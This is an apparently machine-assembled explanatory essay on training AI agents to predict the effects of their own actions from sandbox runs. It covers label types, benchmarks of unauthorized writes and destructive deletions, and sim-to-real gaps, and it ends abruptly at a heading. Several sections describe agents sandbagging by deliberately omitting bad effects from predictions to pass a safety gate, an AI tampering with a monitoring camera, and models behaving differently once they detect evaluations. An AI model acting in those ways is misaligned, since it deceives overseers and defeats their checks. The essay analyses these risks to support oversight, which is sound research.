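# Training AI models to predict the effects of their own actions, with sandboxed software as ground truth

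## Why train AI agents on sandbox outcomes

Training on sandbox outcomes is a method for teaching an AI agent to predict what its own actions will do. The agent proposes an action and states the effects it expects. The developers run the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software where actions really execute but should not affect anything outside, and train the model to predict what happened there. If the method works, a person or program supervising the agent can ask it what an action will do and use the answer to decide whether to allow the action.

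Here, an agent is a language model that issues actions to software (terminal commands, calls to other programs, clicks) and reads the results. The model produces only text. As Wolfe explains in *Agentic World Models*, a surrounding program called the harness gives the model instructions and a list of tools, executes the tool calls in the model's output, returns the results and repeats the cycle.

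Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the loop a standard notation. At step $t$ the environment $e$ has a state $s_t$, and the agent receives an observation $o_t$ that may show only part of it. From the task $g$ and the history $h_t$ of observations and actions so far, the agent's policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a new observation:

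$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}, e).$$

A world model predicts the next state or observation from the history and an action. Asking an agent what its action will do means using the agent as a world model.

Suppose a company tells an agent to free disk space on a shared server. The agent proposes deleting a 400-gigabyte cache folder, because caches normally hold copies that programs can recreate. Two other teams' nightly jobs read from this folder. One team's job can rebuild its files in a few hours, but the other team keeps files there that exist nowhere else. The delete command prints nothing when it succeeds, so the agent's observation is a blank line even though the server's state no longer includes the second team's data.

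Some systems already put a check in front of such actions. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which people work alongside agents. It includes a prompt that has a language model decide whether an action needs human approval, based partly on whether the action is hard to undo and whether it could affect other users. In *DelegationBench* (2026), the proposed actions include moving a file to the trash, and the model under test chooses whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Both checks depend on predicting what the action will affect, and nobody in the example has found out whether the deletion affects other users.

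Gating requires an explicit prediction, because an action runs only if its predicted effects are acceptable. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that uses a world model to assess each candidate action against a set of safety rules. If the gate blocks an action, the agent must propose another, which goes through the same check. On digital office workflows, the gate raised the safety score of all four models they tried, for instance from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100 for Qwen3.5-27B. However, task completion fell for three of the four, and the agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). On simulated household tasks, the safety results were mixed. When Zhao and colleagues scored the predictions separately, models with respectable overall accuracy still missed many risky actions,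 and several did markedly worse when predicting more than one step ahead. These predictors were general-purpose models that had not been trained on recorded outcomes, which is the training the sandbox proposal would add.

### Ignorance, real and feigned

A model may answer badly because it does not know what an action will change. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test environment on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage their IT, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows that run in the background. In one case, an agent assigns equipment to an employee and sees only success messages. But the employee now has more than three items, which triggers a workflow that lowers their security clearance. The lower clearance triggers another workflow, which removes any equipment above the new clearance.

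The models in that study, which date from late 2025 and include GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored under 30% at predicting the database changes an action would cause. Stronger models have appeared since, so the figure is probably out of date. The underlying problem should persist longer, because general knowledge does not include the rules that one company's administrators wrote. Much of the difficulty came from missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 30% of the tasks without breaking a constraint when it could see a log of every database change, compared with 4% when it saw only the tools' replies.

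Or the model may feign ignorance by giving a worse prediction than it could. Suppose the agent in the example has read a configuration file that sets another team's job to use the cache, but still predicts that the deletion will free 400 gigabytes and change nothing else. An overseer who reads only this prediction cannot tell it from an honest mistake. Training could plausibly encourage this behavior if it rewards the agent for finishing tasks while a gate blocks actions with bad predicted effects, because the agent could then finish more tasks by leaving bad effects out of its predictions.

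Feigned ignorance is a form of sandbagging, which *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) defines as a model concealing its true capabilities. In the study, a red team trained some models to underperform unless the prompt contained a trigger such as a password, so the results do not show models sandbagging of their own accord. A blue team then had to work out which of five models were underperforming. It classified one of the five correctly, and two once it could also train the models. Removing the behaviour was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored every sandbagging model to full performance on that task, though demonstrations of other tasks did not. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag because of goals they acquired in training.

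This is mildly encouraging for the sandbox proposal, because a record of what an action did is a correct example of how to answer the question. Training on such records gives the model any information it lacked and penalizes bland answers, whatever their cause.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault whose AI chooses actions by predicting what a security camera will show. Some actions would tamper with the camera. To predict the reassuring picture that results, the AI would have to represent the tampering, and Christiano and colleagues wanted to train it to report such facts when questioned before an action. But people can train its answers only on cases they can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this limit. It defines a variable as latent for the developers if they do not observe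 it, and training feedback cannot depend directly on a latent variable. An instrumented sandbox lets developers observe more of these variables. On the real server they may be unable to see which team's job broke, but in the sandbox they can look it up and train on it.

### The trouble with waiting for real outcomes

The alternative of letting the agent act for real and learn from the results scales badly because feedback can be slow, as Yang (2026) explains in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*. In machine learning engineering, a single action such as training a model can take days, and in science, validating a result can take months.

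Delay also harms the learning itself. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps changing while a result is pending, so the result concerns an action that an older version of the model chose. Standard algorithms correct for this mismatch with the ratio of the action's probability under the current version to its probability under the older one. Yang points out that this ratio can grow or vanish exponentially with the number of updates in between. If each update made the action 5% more likely, a hundred updates would bring the ratio to about 130. The algorithms assume a ratio close to one, so they either discard such a result by clipping or let a few such results dominate the update.

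Yang also notes that an agent practising on a live user account can mishandle someone's money or take irreversible actions on the internet. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) adds that when actions are costly or irreversible, an agent may be unable to test alternatives by executing them. The company in the example can delete the real cache only once, and afterwards it can't find out what would have happened if the agent had compressed old logs instead.

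Researchers who train forecasters on real-world questions have to wait for the answers. The training loop in *FutureWorld* (2026) collects questions at 20:00, looks for answers at 20:30 the next day and discards the questions it cannot resolve. The median training question in *AlphaBet* (2026) has a horizon of 8 days. *Future-as-Label* (2026) frames the events such forecasters learn from as resolving independently of the model. The effect of an agent's action, however, exists only once something runs the action, and a sandbox can run it on demand.

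A sandbox reliably prevents most of the harm from an agent's mistakes, but it does not speed everything up. A delete command takes seconds, while a training run that needs three days of computing still takes three days. Damage that would surface at the end of the quarter shows up only if someone moves the sandbox's clock forward.

Yang recommends learning a world model from real interaction data rather than using simulators that engineers write by hand, because policies that learn in those simulators often do worse in reality. A sandbox that runs the actual software avoids part of this objection because its delete command is real, but somebody still has to add the other teams' jobs to the sandbox.

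### The proposal, step by step

One round of training on the disk-space example would go like this.

1. Snapshot: the developers copy the server's files, settings and scheduled jobs into a sandbox, in a form they can restore later.
2. Prediction: the agent proposes to delete the cache and, before anything runs, commits to a list of effects. It expects the folder to disappear and 400 gigabytes to become free.
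3. Execution: the sandbox runs the delete command on the copy and then, if the developers thought of it, the nightly jobs.
4. Recording: monitoring software compares the state before and after. It finds the two effects that the agent predicted, plus one job that fails for lack of its files and one that spends hours rebuilding them. This record, which can take several forms, is the consequence label.
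5. Scoring: a program compares the prediction with the label.
6. Update: training adjusts the model so that the recorded effects become more likely as its answer, through one of several loss functions, and the developers restore the snapshot for the next attempt.

Gupta and colleagues use a scoring rule for database changes that would carry over to the example. They divide the number of changes in both the predicted set $\hat{O}$ and the recorded set $O^*$ by the number in either:

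$$\text{score} = \frac{|\hat{O} \cap O^*|}{|\hat{O} \cup O^*|}.$$

The agent predicted two of the four effects and none that didn't happen, so it scores 2/4, or 0.5. A prediction that listed every conceivable disaster would also score badly, because false alarms enlarge the denominator. However, the rule counts every effect equally, even though the lost files matter much more than the freed gigabytes.

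Parts of this approach are already in use. In *MLE-World* (2026), each machine learning program that an agent runs becomes one training example, in which the input is the program and its execution context and the target is the recorded outcome. Wolfe observes that ordinary agent training leaves the environment's responses out of the objective, although every run contains them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training a model to predict these responses raised its accuracy on terminal tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%, which still leaves more than a fifth of the predictions wrong. In one example, the model had two of a mail server's processing steps in the wrong order before training and wasted its attempts on a fix that could not work. After training, it got the order right. The accuracy figure covers only responses that the agent would see, so it is little evidence of how well the model predicts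 effects that never reach the screen.

Running every candidate action in a sandbox first is an alternative to training a model to predict the effects. When Zhao and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score was 84.7, no better than the 85.1 with the model's own predictions, because verifying a single step did not prevent violations later in the task. A trained model can also choose an action without an up-to-date copy of the real system, which may not exist, or full change logs, which Gupta and colleagues note are slow, costly and often require special access.

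### The argument in five premises

An overseer who relies on such a model in real use is relying on a chain of five premises, each of which can fail.

1. The label records what the action did in the sandbox. This fails if the monitoring misses an effect, as it would if recording stopped before the nightly jobs ran.
2. The sandbox matches reality in what matters. This fails if the copy lacks the other teams' jobs or runs under different settings, since, as *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) emphasises, the same action can have different effects under different configurations.
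3. Training on the labels yields good predictions, also about the model's own actions. This fails if the model learns the common effects and misses the rare harmful ones, or drifts towards actions whose effects are easy to predict.
4. The skill carries over to real settings. This fails if the model has learned the habits of its training servers and then meets a company that does things differently.
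5. The model answers the same way when it believes the effects are real. This fails if its candour depends on the belief that it is in a sandbox.

Therefore an overseer can rely on its predictions.

The theorem of Friedl and colleagues bears most directly on premise 5. They prove that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. An honest agent and one that works out what the evaluator will mark as correct can give identical answers throughout training, so the feedback cannot separate them. In a sandbox, a model that reports what the action will do and a model that reports what the monitoring will record earn the same score in every round. Their reports differ where the monitoring misses an effect or is absent. The theorem does not show how likely training is to produce a dishonest agent.

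Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to avoid the problem by design. They also want a predictor to estimate the harm of candidate actions, but they separate honest prediction from prediction that aims to influence outcomes. Their safety argument requires that the model's deployed outputs never feed back into its training. An agent that learns from the results of its own proposed actions does not obviously meet that condition, so the argument gives little assurance that such an agent is safe.

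It may be hard to tell which premise has failed. Suppose the model's answer on the real server omits the other team's files. The model may never have learned to look for such things at an unfamiliar company, or it may have learned to but answer differently because it takes the server to be real. Developers can check for missing skill by trying the model on servers it has never seen. To check for a change in behaviour, they need a test that the model mistakes for real use, but Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can already detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

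## What a sandbox can record as the effect of an action

According to Premise 1, the label records what the action did in the sandbox. Whether this is true depends partly on what the developers use as the label, because a single command leaves several kinds of evidence. In the disk-space example, the agent deletes a 400-gigabyte cache on a copy of the server, and that night two other teams' jobs try to read files from it. Developers could take any of five labels from this run.

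| Kind of label | What it is | Label for deleting the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Returned observation | What the software sends back to the agent | A blank line |
| State difference | What changed in files, databases, processes or messages | The folder is gone and 400 gigabytes are free; after the nightly jobs, also one failed job and one that spent hours rebuilding its files |
| Effect class | The kind of change, such as reading, writing or destroying | Destroys |
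| Task outcome | Whether the agent reached its goal | Success, because the disk has space again |
| Judgement of harm | Whether the change was bad, and for whom | Harm to the team whose files existed nowhere else |

A program can save the observation and compute the state difference without judging whether the result is good or bad. To assign an effect class, check whether the goal was met, or detect harm, it needs a written standard, and people disagree about such standards.

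### A blank line can hide a large deletion

The observation is the easiest label to collect, since the harness already passes this text to the agent and only has to save it. For a terminal command, the harness can also save the exit code, which is zero if the program finished without an error. Other tools return error fields or status flags for the same purpose.

A command's output and exit code describe how it ran, but can reveal little about what it changed. On Linux, the forced delete command `rm -rf` prints nothing and returns zero whether it has deleted 400 gigabytes or the folder never existed. A model trained only on output and exit codes would correctly predict no output and a zero in both cases. In the notation of the agent loop, the observation $o_{t+1}$ depends on the state $s_{t+1}$, but many states produce the same observation. Training on observations can't teach the model to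 tell those states apart unless a later command exposes the difference.

Agents also misread observations. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates coding agents by what they do in sandboxed project folders. In one task, the user asks the agent to test a database migration script that contains disguised commands to drop the users and orders tables. GPT-5.4 and Ling-flash-2.0 both ran the script and lost both tables, so the state difference was the same for both agents. GPT-5.4 then inspected the script, identified the data loss and stopped. Ling-flash-2.0 ran the script again and wrongly concluded that the tables were missing because nobody had set up the database yet.

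An observation can also be wrong. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models unethical workplace requests and the tools to carry them out. The tools returned simulated replies during the test, and the researchers later applied the stored tool calls to a synthetic organization to see their effects. Qwen3-32B complied with a request to exclude all single mothers from a hiring process. The tool's reply listed 20 affected candidates and 18 remaining, and the model passed these figures on to the user. The same call excluded 8 of 100 candidates when the researchers ran it on the synthetic organization. A model trained on the tool's reply would have learned to predict a number that wasn't computed from any actual state.

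### Comparing the state before and after

To obtain the state difference for files, a program can list every path before and after the action, together with a checksum (a short code that it computes from the file's contents), and look for paths that vanished, appeared or changed. For a database, it can treat the state as a set of records $S$ and compute

$$\text{removed} = S_{\text{before}} \setminus S_{\text{after}}, \qquad \text{added} = S_{\text{after}} \setminus S_{\text{before}}.$$

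An edited record turns up in both sets, with its old contents in one and its new contents in the other.

This comparison also picks up changes that the action did not cause. If some other program on the server trims its logs in the same minute, the missing log entries end up in the label. Developers can deal with this by restoring the snapshot and running the sandbox a second time without the action. The effect of action $a$ is then the difference between the two end states:

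$$\Delta(a, T) = \text{diff}\big(\text{run}(s_0, a, T),\ \text{run}(s_0, \text{no action}, T)\big),$$

where $s_0$ is the snapshot and $T$ is how long the sandbox keeps running. The choice of $T$ matters a great deal. After one minute, the cache deletion has freed 400 gigabytes and broken nothing. After one night, it has broken a job. Restoring the snapshot also lets developers repeat an action whose result varies and record how often it succeeds.

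After an agent has finished, a program can replay its stored tool calls from the starting state without running the model again. If the program takes a snapshot after every call, it can also identify which call made each change. This matters for training a model to predict the effects of single actions. Comparing only the first and last states doesn't link changes to calls, and it misses changes that were later undone, such as a file the agent created and then deleted.

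Hu and colleagues store state deltas, their term for state differences, along with the commands and outputs of each run. One of their 716 tasks closely resembles the disk-space example. The user asks the agent to handle one project's stale build files in a cache shared with two other projects. One tool moves only that project's files into quarantine. A faster tool runs `rm -rf shared-cache/*`, which deletes the other projects' files too. Both tools are plausible choices, but the deltas record a limited move for the first and a deletion for the second.

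Some deltas in SABER come from comparing states, but others are declared in the task file. For the faster tool, the file declares in advance that a call deletes something from the file system. That is safe enough when the tool is one short command that the task's author wrote. For more complicated software, declared deltas would be much less useful as training labels, because the model would learn what the author expected to happen instead of what does happen.

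A sandbox needs a different way to record actions that reach beyond the machine. The SABER sandboxes have no network connection, the harness intercepts common network commands, and simulated services stand in for outside ones. An interceptor can record what the agent tried to send and to which address, but not what the recipient would have done next. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well they can measure later effects. How closely the simulated services resemble real ones is discussed under premise 2.

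### Sorting changes into effect classes

A full list of changed files can run to thousands of lines, and an overseer often wants to know first what kind of change is coming. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, sort tools into four effect classes:

- Pure tools need nothing but their inputs, for example to turn "next Friday" into a date.
- Read tools look something up and leave everything as it was.
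- Write tools make changes that someone could still put right afterwards, such as moving a calendar event.
- Destructive tools make changes that nobody can undo, because they delete data, affect other people or spend money.

Whether a call counts as a write or as destructive depends on its consequences. Sending an email counts as destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipients have read it. Each tool is also labeled with whether it is idempotent (calling it twice with the same inputs leaves the same state as calling it once) and with a "footprint" that lists the resources it reads and writes. A program can use these labels to search a recorded run for, for instance, every destructive call that the user never confirmed, without human labels or a second model as a judge.

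In that work, the tools' designers declare the classes themselves. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) instead derives as much as possible by running the tools. It starts from the multi-turn tasks in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common test of tool use. In these tasks, models operate eight simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. For each of the services' 128 functions, Kovalenko and Redchych collected calls with snapshots of the state before and after. The calls came from 5,188 traces, made up of 800 reference solutions from the leaderboard and 4,388 logged conversations with six models, whose mistakes covered cases that the reference solutions never reach. Another 2,041 successful probe calls, made from a range of sampled states, covered remaining gaps in these traces.

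A function counts as a write if any successful call changed the state, and as a read otherwise. A write counts as idempotent if, in every probe, repeating the call changed nothing further. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that this is evidence of idempotence, not proof, because the probes only sample the possible states. They classified 79 functions as reads and 49 as writes.

Some results differ from what the documentation suggests. Deleting a file and cancelling an order turned out to be idempotent, because the second attempt fails without changing anything, but copying a file did not. The snapshots also include hidden state that the leaderboard's checker skips, such as the file system's current directory. An agent that moves into the wrong directory therefore passes the leaderboard's check unless a later call exposes the mistake.

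Kovalenko and Redchych argue for measurement partly on the ground that their earlier hand labels wrongly classed `cd`, which changes the current directory, as a write and `mv`, which moves or renames a file, as destructive. But their new results don't clearly overturn either label. Their text counts `cd` among the 49 writes, as a function that changes only hidden state, though their table of results lists it separately. The final labels still have `mv` as destructive, because one annotator marked it so, reasoning that the original path disappears. Measurement showed what the two commands change but could not settle how to classify those changes. The idempotence results are a better argument for measuring, because someone reading the documentation would probably have got them wrong.

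One function, which fetches the outside temperature from a weather site, returns an error by design, so there were no successful calls to learn from. The researchers classified it as a read because the state stayed the same through 82 failed calls. That is a sensible guess for a temperature lookup, but it would be dangerous as a general rule. If an agent tries to pay an invoice in a sandbox with no network connection, the payment fails every time and changes nothing, so the same reasoning would label it a harmless read. A label from a failed call records only the effect of failure, so training data should distinguish calls that ran and changed nothing from calls that never ran successfully.

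Kovalenko and Redchych relied on judgement only to classify which writes are destructive. A program proposed candidates by checking the state differences for a removed entry, a changed balance, or a new entry in someone else's inbox, timeline or thread. Two people and two language models then labelled all the functions independently. All four agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. On three others, the two people disagreed with the two models. Only the models considered overwriting a file destructive, and only the people considered removing an empty directory destructive. To be cautious, the researchers called a function destructive if any annotator did, which gave 24 destructive functions.

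The number of destructive calls depends heavily on which labels are used. When Claude Haiku 5.5 worked through the leaderboard's tasks, the same behaviour counted as 70 destructive calls beyond those in the reference solutions under one annotator's labels, and 201 under the final labels. The ranking of models hardly changes, so the disagreement matters little to a developer who only wants to compare them. It matters more when training a model to predict "destructive", because the chosen labels determine which answers are treated as correct in the disputed cases.

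### Success, permission and harm

Most agent training already labels runs by task outcome, which is a poor substitute for a record of side effects. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models in SABER, over 9,308 runs. The agent completed the task in 5,794 of them, judging by its actions or its own claim, and 3,869 of those, about two thirds, also contained a safety violation. Because the tasks contain deliberate traps, these results are weak evidence of how often agents cause damage in ordinary work, but they do show how weakly success and safety can be connected. In the disk-space example, a check on free space would reward deleting the cache without detecting the lost files.

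*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects by asking what the user permitted. Its benchmark, SABench, consists of 201 office tasks with email, calendar and ticket tools. Each task comes with a set of goal conditions and, separately, a set of changes that the user authorized. After a run $\tau$, a deterministic program (the "oracle") extracts the successful writes $W(\tau)$, replays them in order on the initial state to check the goal, and computes the unauthorized ones:

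$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}).$$

Here CD stands for "collateral damage", $A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains the writes that the task authorizes, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ contains minor bookkeeping writes, such as marking an email as read after replying to it. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a technical fault. Four of the eleven models sent the reply but also added an unrequested comment to an internal ticket about the same fault, which a check for the reply alone would miss.

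Unauthorized writes occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with an ambiguous request, such as forwarding an email when two emails fit the description, and 8.4% on the remaining tasks. On the ambiguous tasks, the oracle counts any write before a clarifying question as a violation. The models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from around early 2026, so current rates may differ.

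The oracle gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict depends on the permissions somebody wrote into each task. Allowing any extra change to an object that the user had already let the agent change lowers the overall rate from 15.2% to 13.3%. Counting only changes that people outside the workspace can see lowers it to 7.6%. Three outside annotators reviewed 106 writes without seeing the oracle's verdicts and reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the oracle 72 times, and in all six disagreements the oracle had flagged a write that the majority considered authorized. The oracle therefore seems somewhat strict but otherwise reasonable, at least on writes where the annotators reached a clear majority.

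Whether an action was authorized also doesn't determine whether it caused harm. The unrequested comment on the ticket probably hurt no one. But an administrator who doesn't know what the cache contains might authorize its deletion, and the second team would still lose its files. The SABench paper states that it measures compliance with authorization and does not measure the severity of the consequences.

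Lumen-bench shows most clearly why a change of state should not be treated as evidence of harm. Bonás and colleagues replayed the stored calls from 16,822 responses. The synthetic organization's state changed in 74% of the responses in which a model simply complied with the unethical request, and in 98% of those that a judge model had classed as harmless redirections. A model that redirects a request by reporting it to the compliance department, for example, changes the state by sending a message. A training label that equated change with harm would therefore teach a model to predict harm from responses meant to prevent it.

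Individual counters can also be too high or too low. The replay counted 1,602 file deletions, but its delete function logs a deletion even if no file matches the path. When Qwen3-14B tried to filter out job candidates by social background, the replay excluded nobody because the filter's criteria didn't match any attribute in the synthetic records. Bonás and colleagues therefore describe the counters as simulated effects, not validated harms.

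To decide whether a run was harmful, SABER has to add rules and a language model's review to what the sandbox records. Each task comes with patterns for harmful commands and tool calls, and general rules cover harms such as destructive changes to files and leaks of sensitive data. A run counts as a violation if any pattern or rule matches. A language model then reads the run and can add a violation that the rules missed, such as a leak made up of several innocent-looking steps, but it can't overturn one that the rules found. In the shared-cache task, the rule matches the name of the faster tool, so calling that tool counts as a violation regardless of what the call deletes.

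All this favours state differences as the main training target. If a model predicts what will change, the overseer can judge those changes and later apply a stricter or looser standard without retraining the model. Training the model to predict verdicts instead would build in one standard, including the places where annotators disagreed. Somebody still has to condense the raw difference, though, because an overseer can't read every file in a 400-gigabyte cache, and a summary such as "deletes files that two other teams use" already reflects a view about what matters.

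### Effects that nobody thought to watch

One objection to premise 1 is that a sandbox records only the effects its designers anticipated. In CAREFUL-Bench's simulated services, for example, contacting customer support changes nothing and placing a stock order does not reduce the account's balance, because nobody programmed those consequences. Kovalenko and Redchych acknowledge that their method can't detect effects the simulator doesn't model, and rely on human labels for those cases.

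Real software is better in this respect because its effects happen whether or not anyone planned to record them, and comparing the whole disk before and after an action can catch changes that no one anticipated. But the comparison also picks up a lot of noise from clocks, random numbers and temporary files, which the designer has to filter out. CAREFUL-Bench excludes four such items from its snapshots. One is a stored price quote, which the flight-pricing function creates and the booking function then uses. If the snapshots had included the quote, looking up a price would have counted as a write under the paper's own rule. Most people would probably want the quote left out, but excluding it shows that even an apparently mechanical label depends on someone's view of which changes count.

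Gaps in the recording do more damage in training than in evaluation. Suppose the monitoring of the disk-space sandbox stops before the nightly jobs run, so the label contains only the missing folder and the 400 free gigabytes. Under the overlap rule of Gupta and colleagues, an agent that predicts all four effects scores 2/4, or 0.5, because the program counts the two broken jobs as false alarms, while an agent that predicts only the folder and the free space scores 1.0. If this happens often enough, training will teach the model to leave out the delayed effects that an overseer most needs to know about.

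Developers can reduce this problem by storing, with each label, a description of what the instruments covered and for how long. The scoring program can then ignore predictions outside that coverage and penalize only those that the recording contradicts. Developers can also test the instruments by planting known effects in the sandbox, such as a job that fails three hours after a deletion, and checking that the label includes them. Like the original monitoring, this test is limited to effects that people have thought of. Ignoring predictions outside the coverage also has a limit, because it removes the penalty for mentioning unrecorded effects but doesn't train the model to predict them correctly. An overseer who knows the coverage can at least tell which of the model's predictions have no training signal behind them.

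## How well sandbox labels match real outcomes

Premise 2 is that the sandbox matches reality in what matters. A label can record the sandbox perfectly and still mislead an overseer who wants to know what will happen on the real server. Suppose the developers copy the server's disk but not the separate machine that runs the other teams' nightly jobs. The sandbox records that the folder disappears and 400 gigabytes become free. Both also happen on the real server, but the next morning the second team finds that its job has failed and its files are gone. Better monitoring of the sandbox would not have caught the failure, because those jobs never ran there.

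A label's fidelity is how closely it matches what the same action would have caused in the real setting, on the effects that matter. For an overseer worried about data loss, labels can have high fidelity even if the sandbox gives every file the wrong timestamp. But an exact copy of the disk can still produce low-fidelity labels if the sandbox lacks one job that runs in the real setting.

Fidelity is different from realism, which is how much the sandbox looks like the real thing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measures realism. A language model simulates tool replies in coding sessions, and a judge model tries to tell a real continuation of a session from a simulated one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, after the simulator received extra resources specific to the deployment. This doesn't establish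 that the simulated effects are correct. A blank line after a delete command looks real whether or not the folder held the only copy of someone's files. Realism matters more for whether a model can tell that it is in a sandbox.

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured fidelity by running the same smart-home commands in a simulator and in a real home, where a camera checked the lights. For a property $\phi$, such as "the light is off", let $V_{\text{sim}}$ and $V_{\text{real}}$ be the verdicts in the two settings. They define

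$$\text{Verdict Fidelity} = \Pr[V_{\text{sim}} = V_{\text{real}}], \qquad \text{False Clearance Risk} = \Pr[V_{\text{real}} = \text{fail} \mid V_{\text{sim}} = \text{pass}].$$

All 240 light trials passed in the simulator, but the camera recorded 42 failures, each lasting less than a second. In a pilot, five trials checked a light 0.1 seconds after the command to switch it off. All five passed in the simulator, but the camera showed the light still on each time. Once the lights had time to settle, all 30 pilot trials passed in reality too. The simulator could therefore reliably predict whether the light would go off, but not whether it would be off after 0.1 seconds. A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which effect was checked and when.

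### Which mismatches count

No copy agrees with the real system in every detail, so developers need a rule for which disagreements to worry about. *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses one to score predicted observations, and it splits their content three ways:

- Deterministic content, such as the result of a computation, must match exactly.
- Pre-existing content, such as the version of a compiler that was on the machine from the start, only has to be plausible.
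- Runtime metadata, such as timestamps and process IDs, only needs the right format and range. A predicted process ID of 42731 is as good as the real 18204.

Most of this carries over to sandbox labels. If a computation gives a different result in the sandbox than in the real system, the label is wrong, while differences in process IDs matter only if the agent is about to kill a process. The lenient treatment of pre-existing content is a problem, though. Another team might keep its only copy of some files in the cache, and those files count as pre-existing content. A sandbox that filled the cache with plausible invented files would satisfy the rule, but its labels would omit the loss of the other team's files, which is the effect the overseer most needs to know about.

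The leniency makes sense for *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which scores a model that has no way to determine what is on a particular disk. For consequence labels, a better rule is to count a mismatch if correcting it would change an effect the overseer would act on. Under this rule, a mismatch in compiler version usually doesn't count, but it does if the agent is about to build software that requires a newer version.

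### Four places where the sandbox can differ

Robotics researchers have long studied the "sim-to-real gap", the loss of performance when a robot leaves its simulator. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the idea to agents built on language models. If $\psi_s(\pi)$ and $\psi_r(\pi)$ are the scores of policy $\pi$ in simulation and in reality on the same metric, the gap is

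$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi).$$

They trace the gap to four sources: observation, action, transition and reward.

An observation gap means the agent reads different things in the sandbox than in real use. For example, most tests of tool use give requests in English, while real users write in many languages. In a study by Luo and colleagues that the paper cites, GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of tool calls for English requests and 28.5% for Chinese ones. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often chose the right tool but filled in its parameters in Chinese when the software expected English.

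An action gap is a difference between the sandbox and the real environment in which actions are available or how they execute. Training environments tend to offer a few distinct tools, whereas real ones accumulate tools that overlap. In the disk-space example, the sandbox might have one cleanup command while the real server has two with nearly the same name, one of which also empties the backup folder.

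A transition gap occurs when the same action, in what looks like the same situation, leads to a different next state in the real system than in the sandbox. Simulated tools return clean results every time, but real services can time out, fail halfway or refuse requests when the agent sends too many. File deletion can also differ. On Linux, deleting a file that a running program still has open removes the file's name, but the space stays occupied until the program closes it. Deleting the cache therefore frees all 400 gigabytes at once in an idle sandbox, but only some of that space on the real server if a job is reading from the cache.

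A reward gap arises when the sandbox's score leaves out something people care about, such as delay or usage fees. For example, a check on free disk space does not measure the hours of computing that the first team's job uses to rebuild its files.

These gaps harm the proposed training in different ways. A transition gap makes the label wrong. With an observation or action gap, the labels may be right, but for situations the agent won't meet in real use. A reward gap matters least if the label is a state difference, because that doesn't depend on the score. The boundaries between the four gaps are loose, so the scheme works better as a checklist than as a theory. For example, *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which builds a test from the same categories, classifies misleading tool descriptions as a reward problem because they bias which tool the agent picks, but they could equally be called an observation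 problem.

$G(\pi)$ is also a poor substitute for fidelity, because it compares two overall scores, and errors in opposite directions cancel. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) summarises an example from Seshadri and colleagues in which simulated users, compared with human users, made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Such a simulator could show almost no gap when scores are averaged over both kinds of task.

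### What the copy leaves out

A sandbox contains what somebody thought to copy, and some things are hard to copy at all.

The most obvious omission from the sandbox is other services, such as the machine that runs the nightly jobs or any outside company's system that the server connects to. Developers can add the nightly-job machine if they know about it, but they can only imitate an outside company's system.

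The effect of server load is easier to overlook. Rebuilding the first team's files might take three hours on an idle copy but all night on a server busy with everyone else's work. The job would then miss its deadline, and the sandbox label wouldn't show it. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) lists timing fidelity, which covers clocks, scheduling, delays and deadlines, as something to measure separately from whether sandbox outcomes match deployment outcomes. It also warns against "Simulation success treated as deployment proof".

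Sandbox labels also leave out how other people would respond, so the real outcome can be better or worse than the recorded one. When the second team finds its files missing, someone may recover them from a backup the agent didn't know about, or may restart the failed job twenty times and slow the server for everyone. Moving the sandbox's clock forward triggers scheduled jobs, but it can't reproduce people's decisions.

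Even a few household devices behave in ways that a simulator's designer would probably not include. In the home that Zhan and colleagues instrumented, opening and closing a door 20 times produced 85 recorded changes. When someone switched the television on without using the control software, the software kept reporting the old state, in two cases for at least about 160 seconds. Company software has more parts and more people interacting with them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the largest errors in forecasting a model's behaviour occurred where the simulated environment poorly matched the production environment.

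### Simulated people are too easy to deal with

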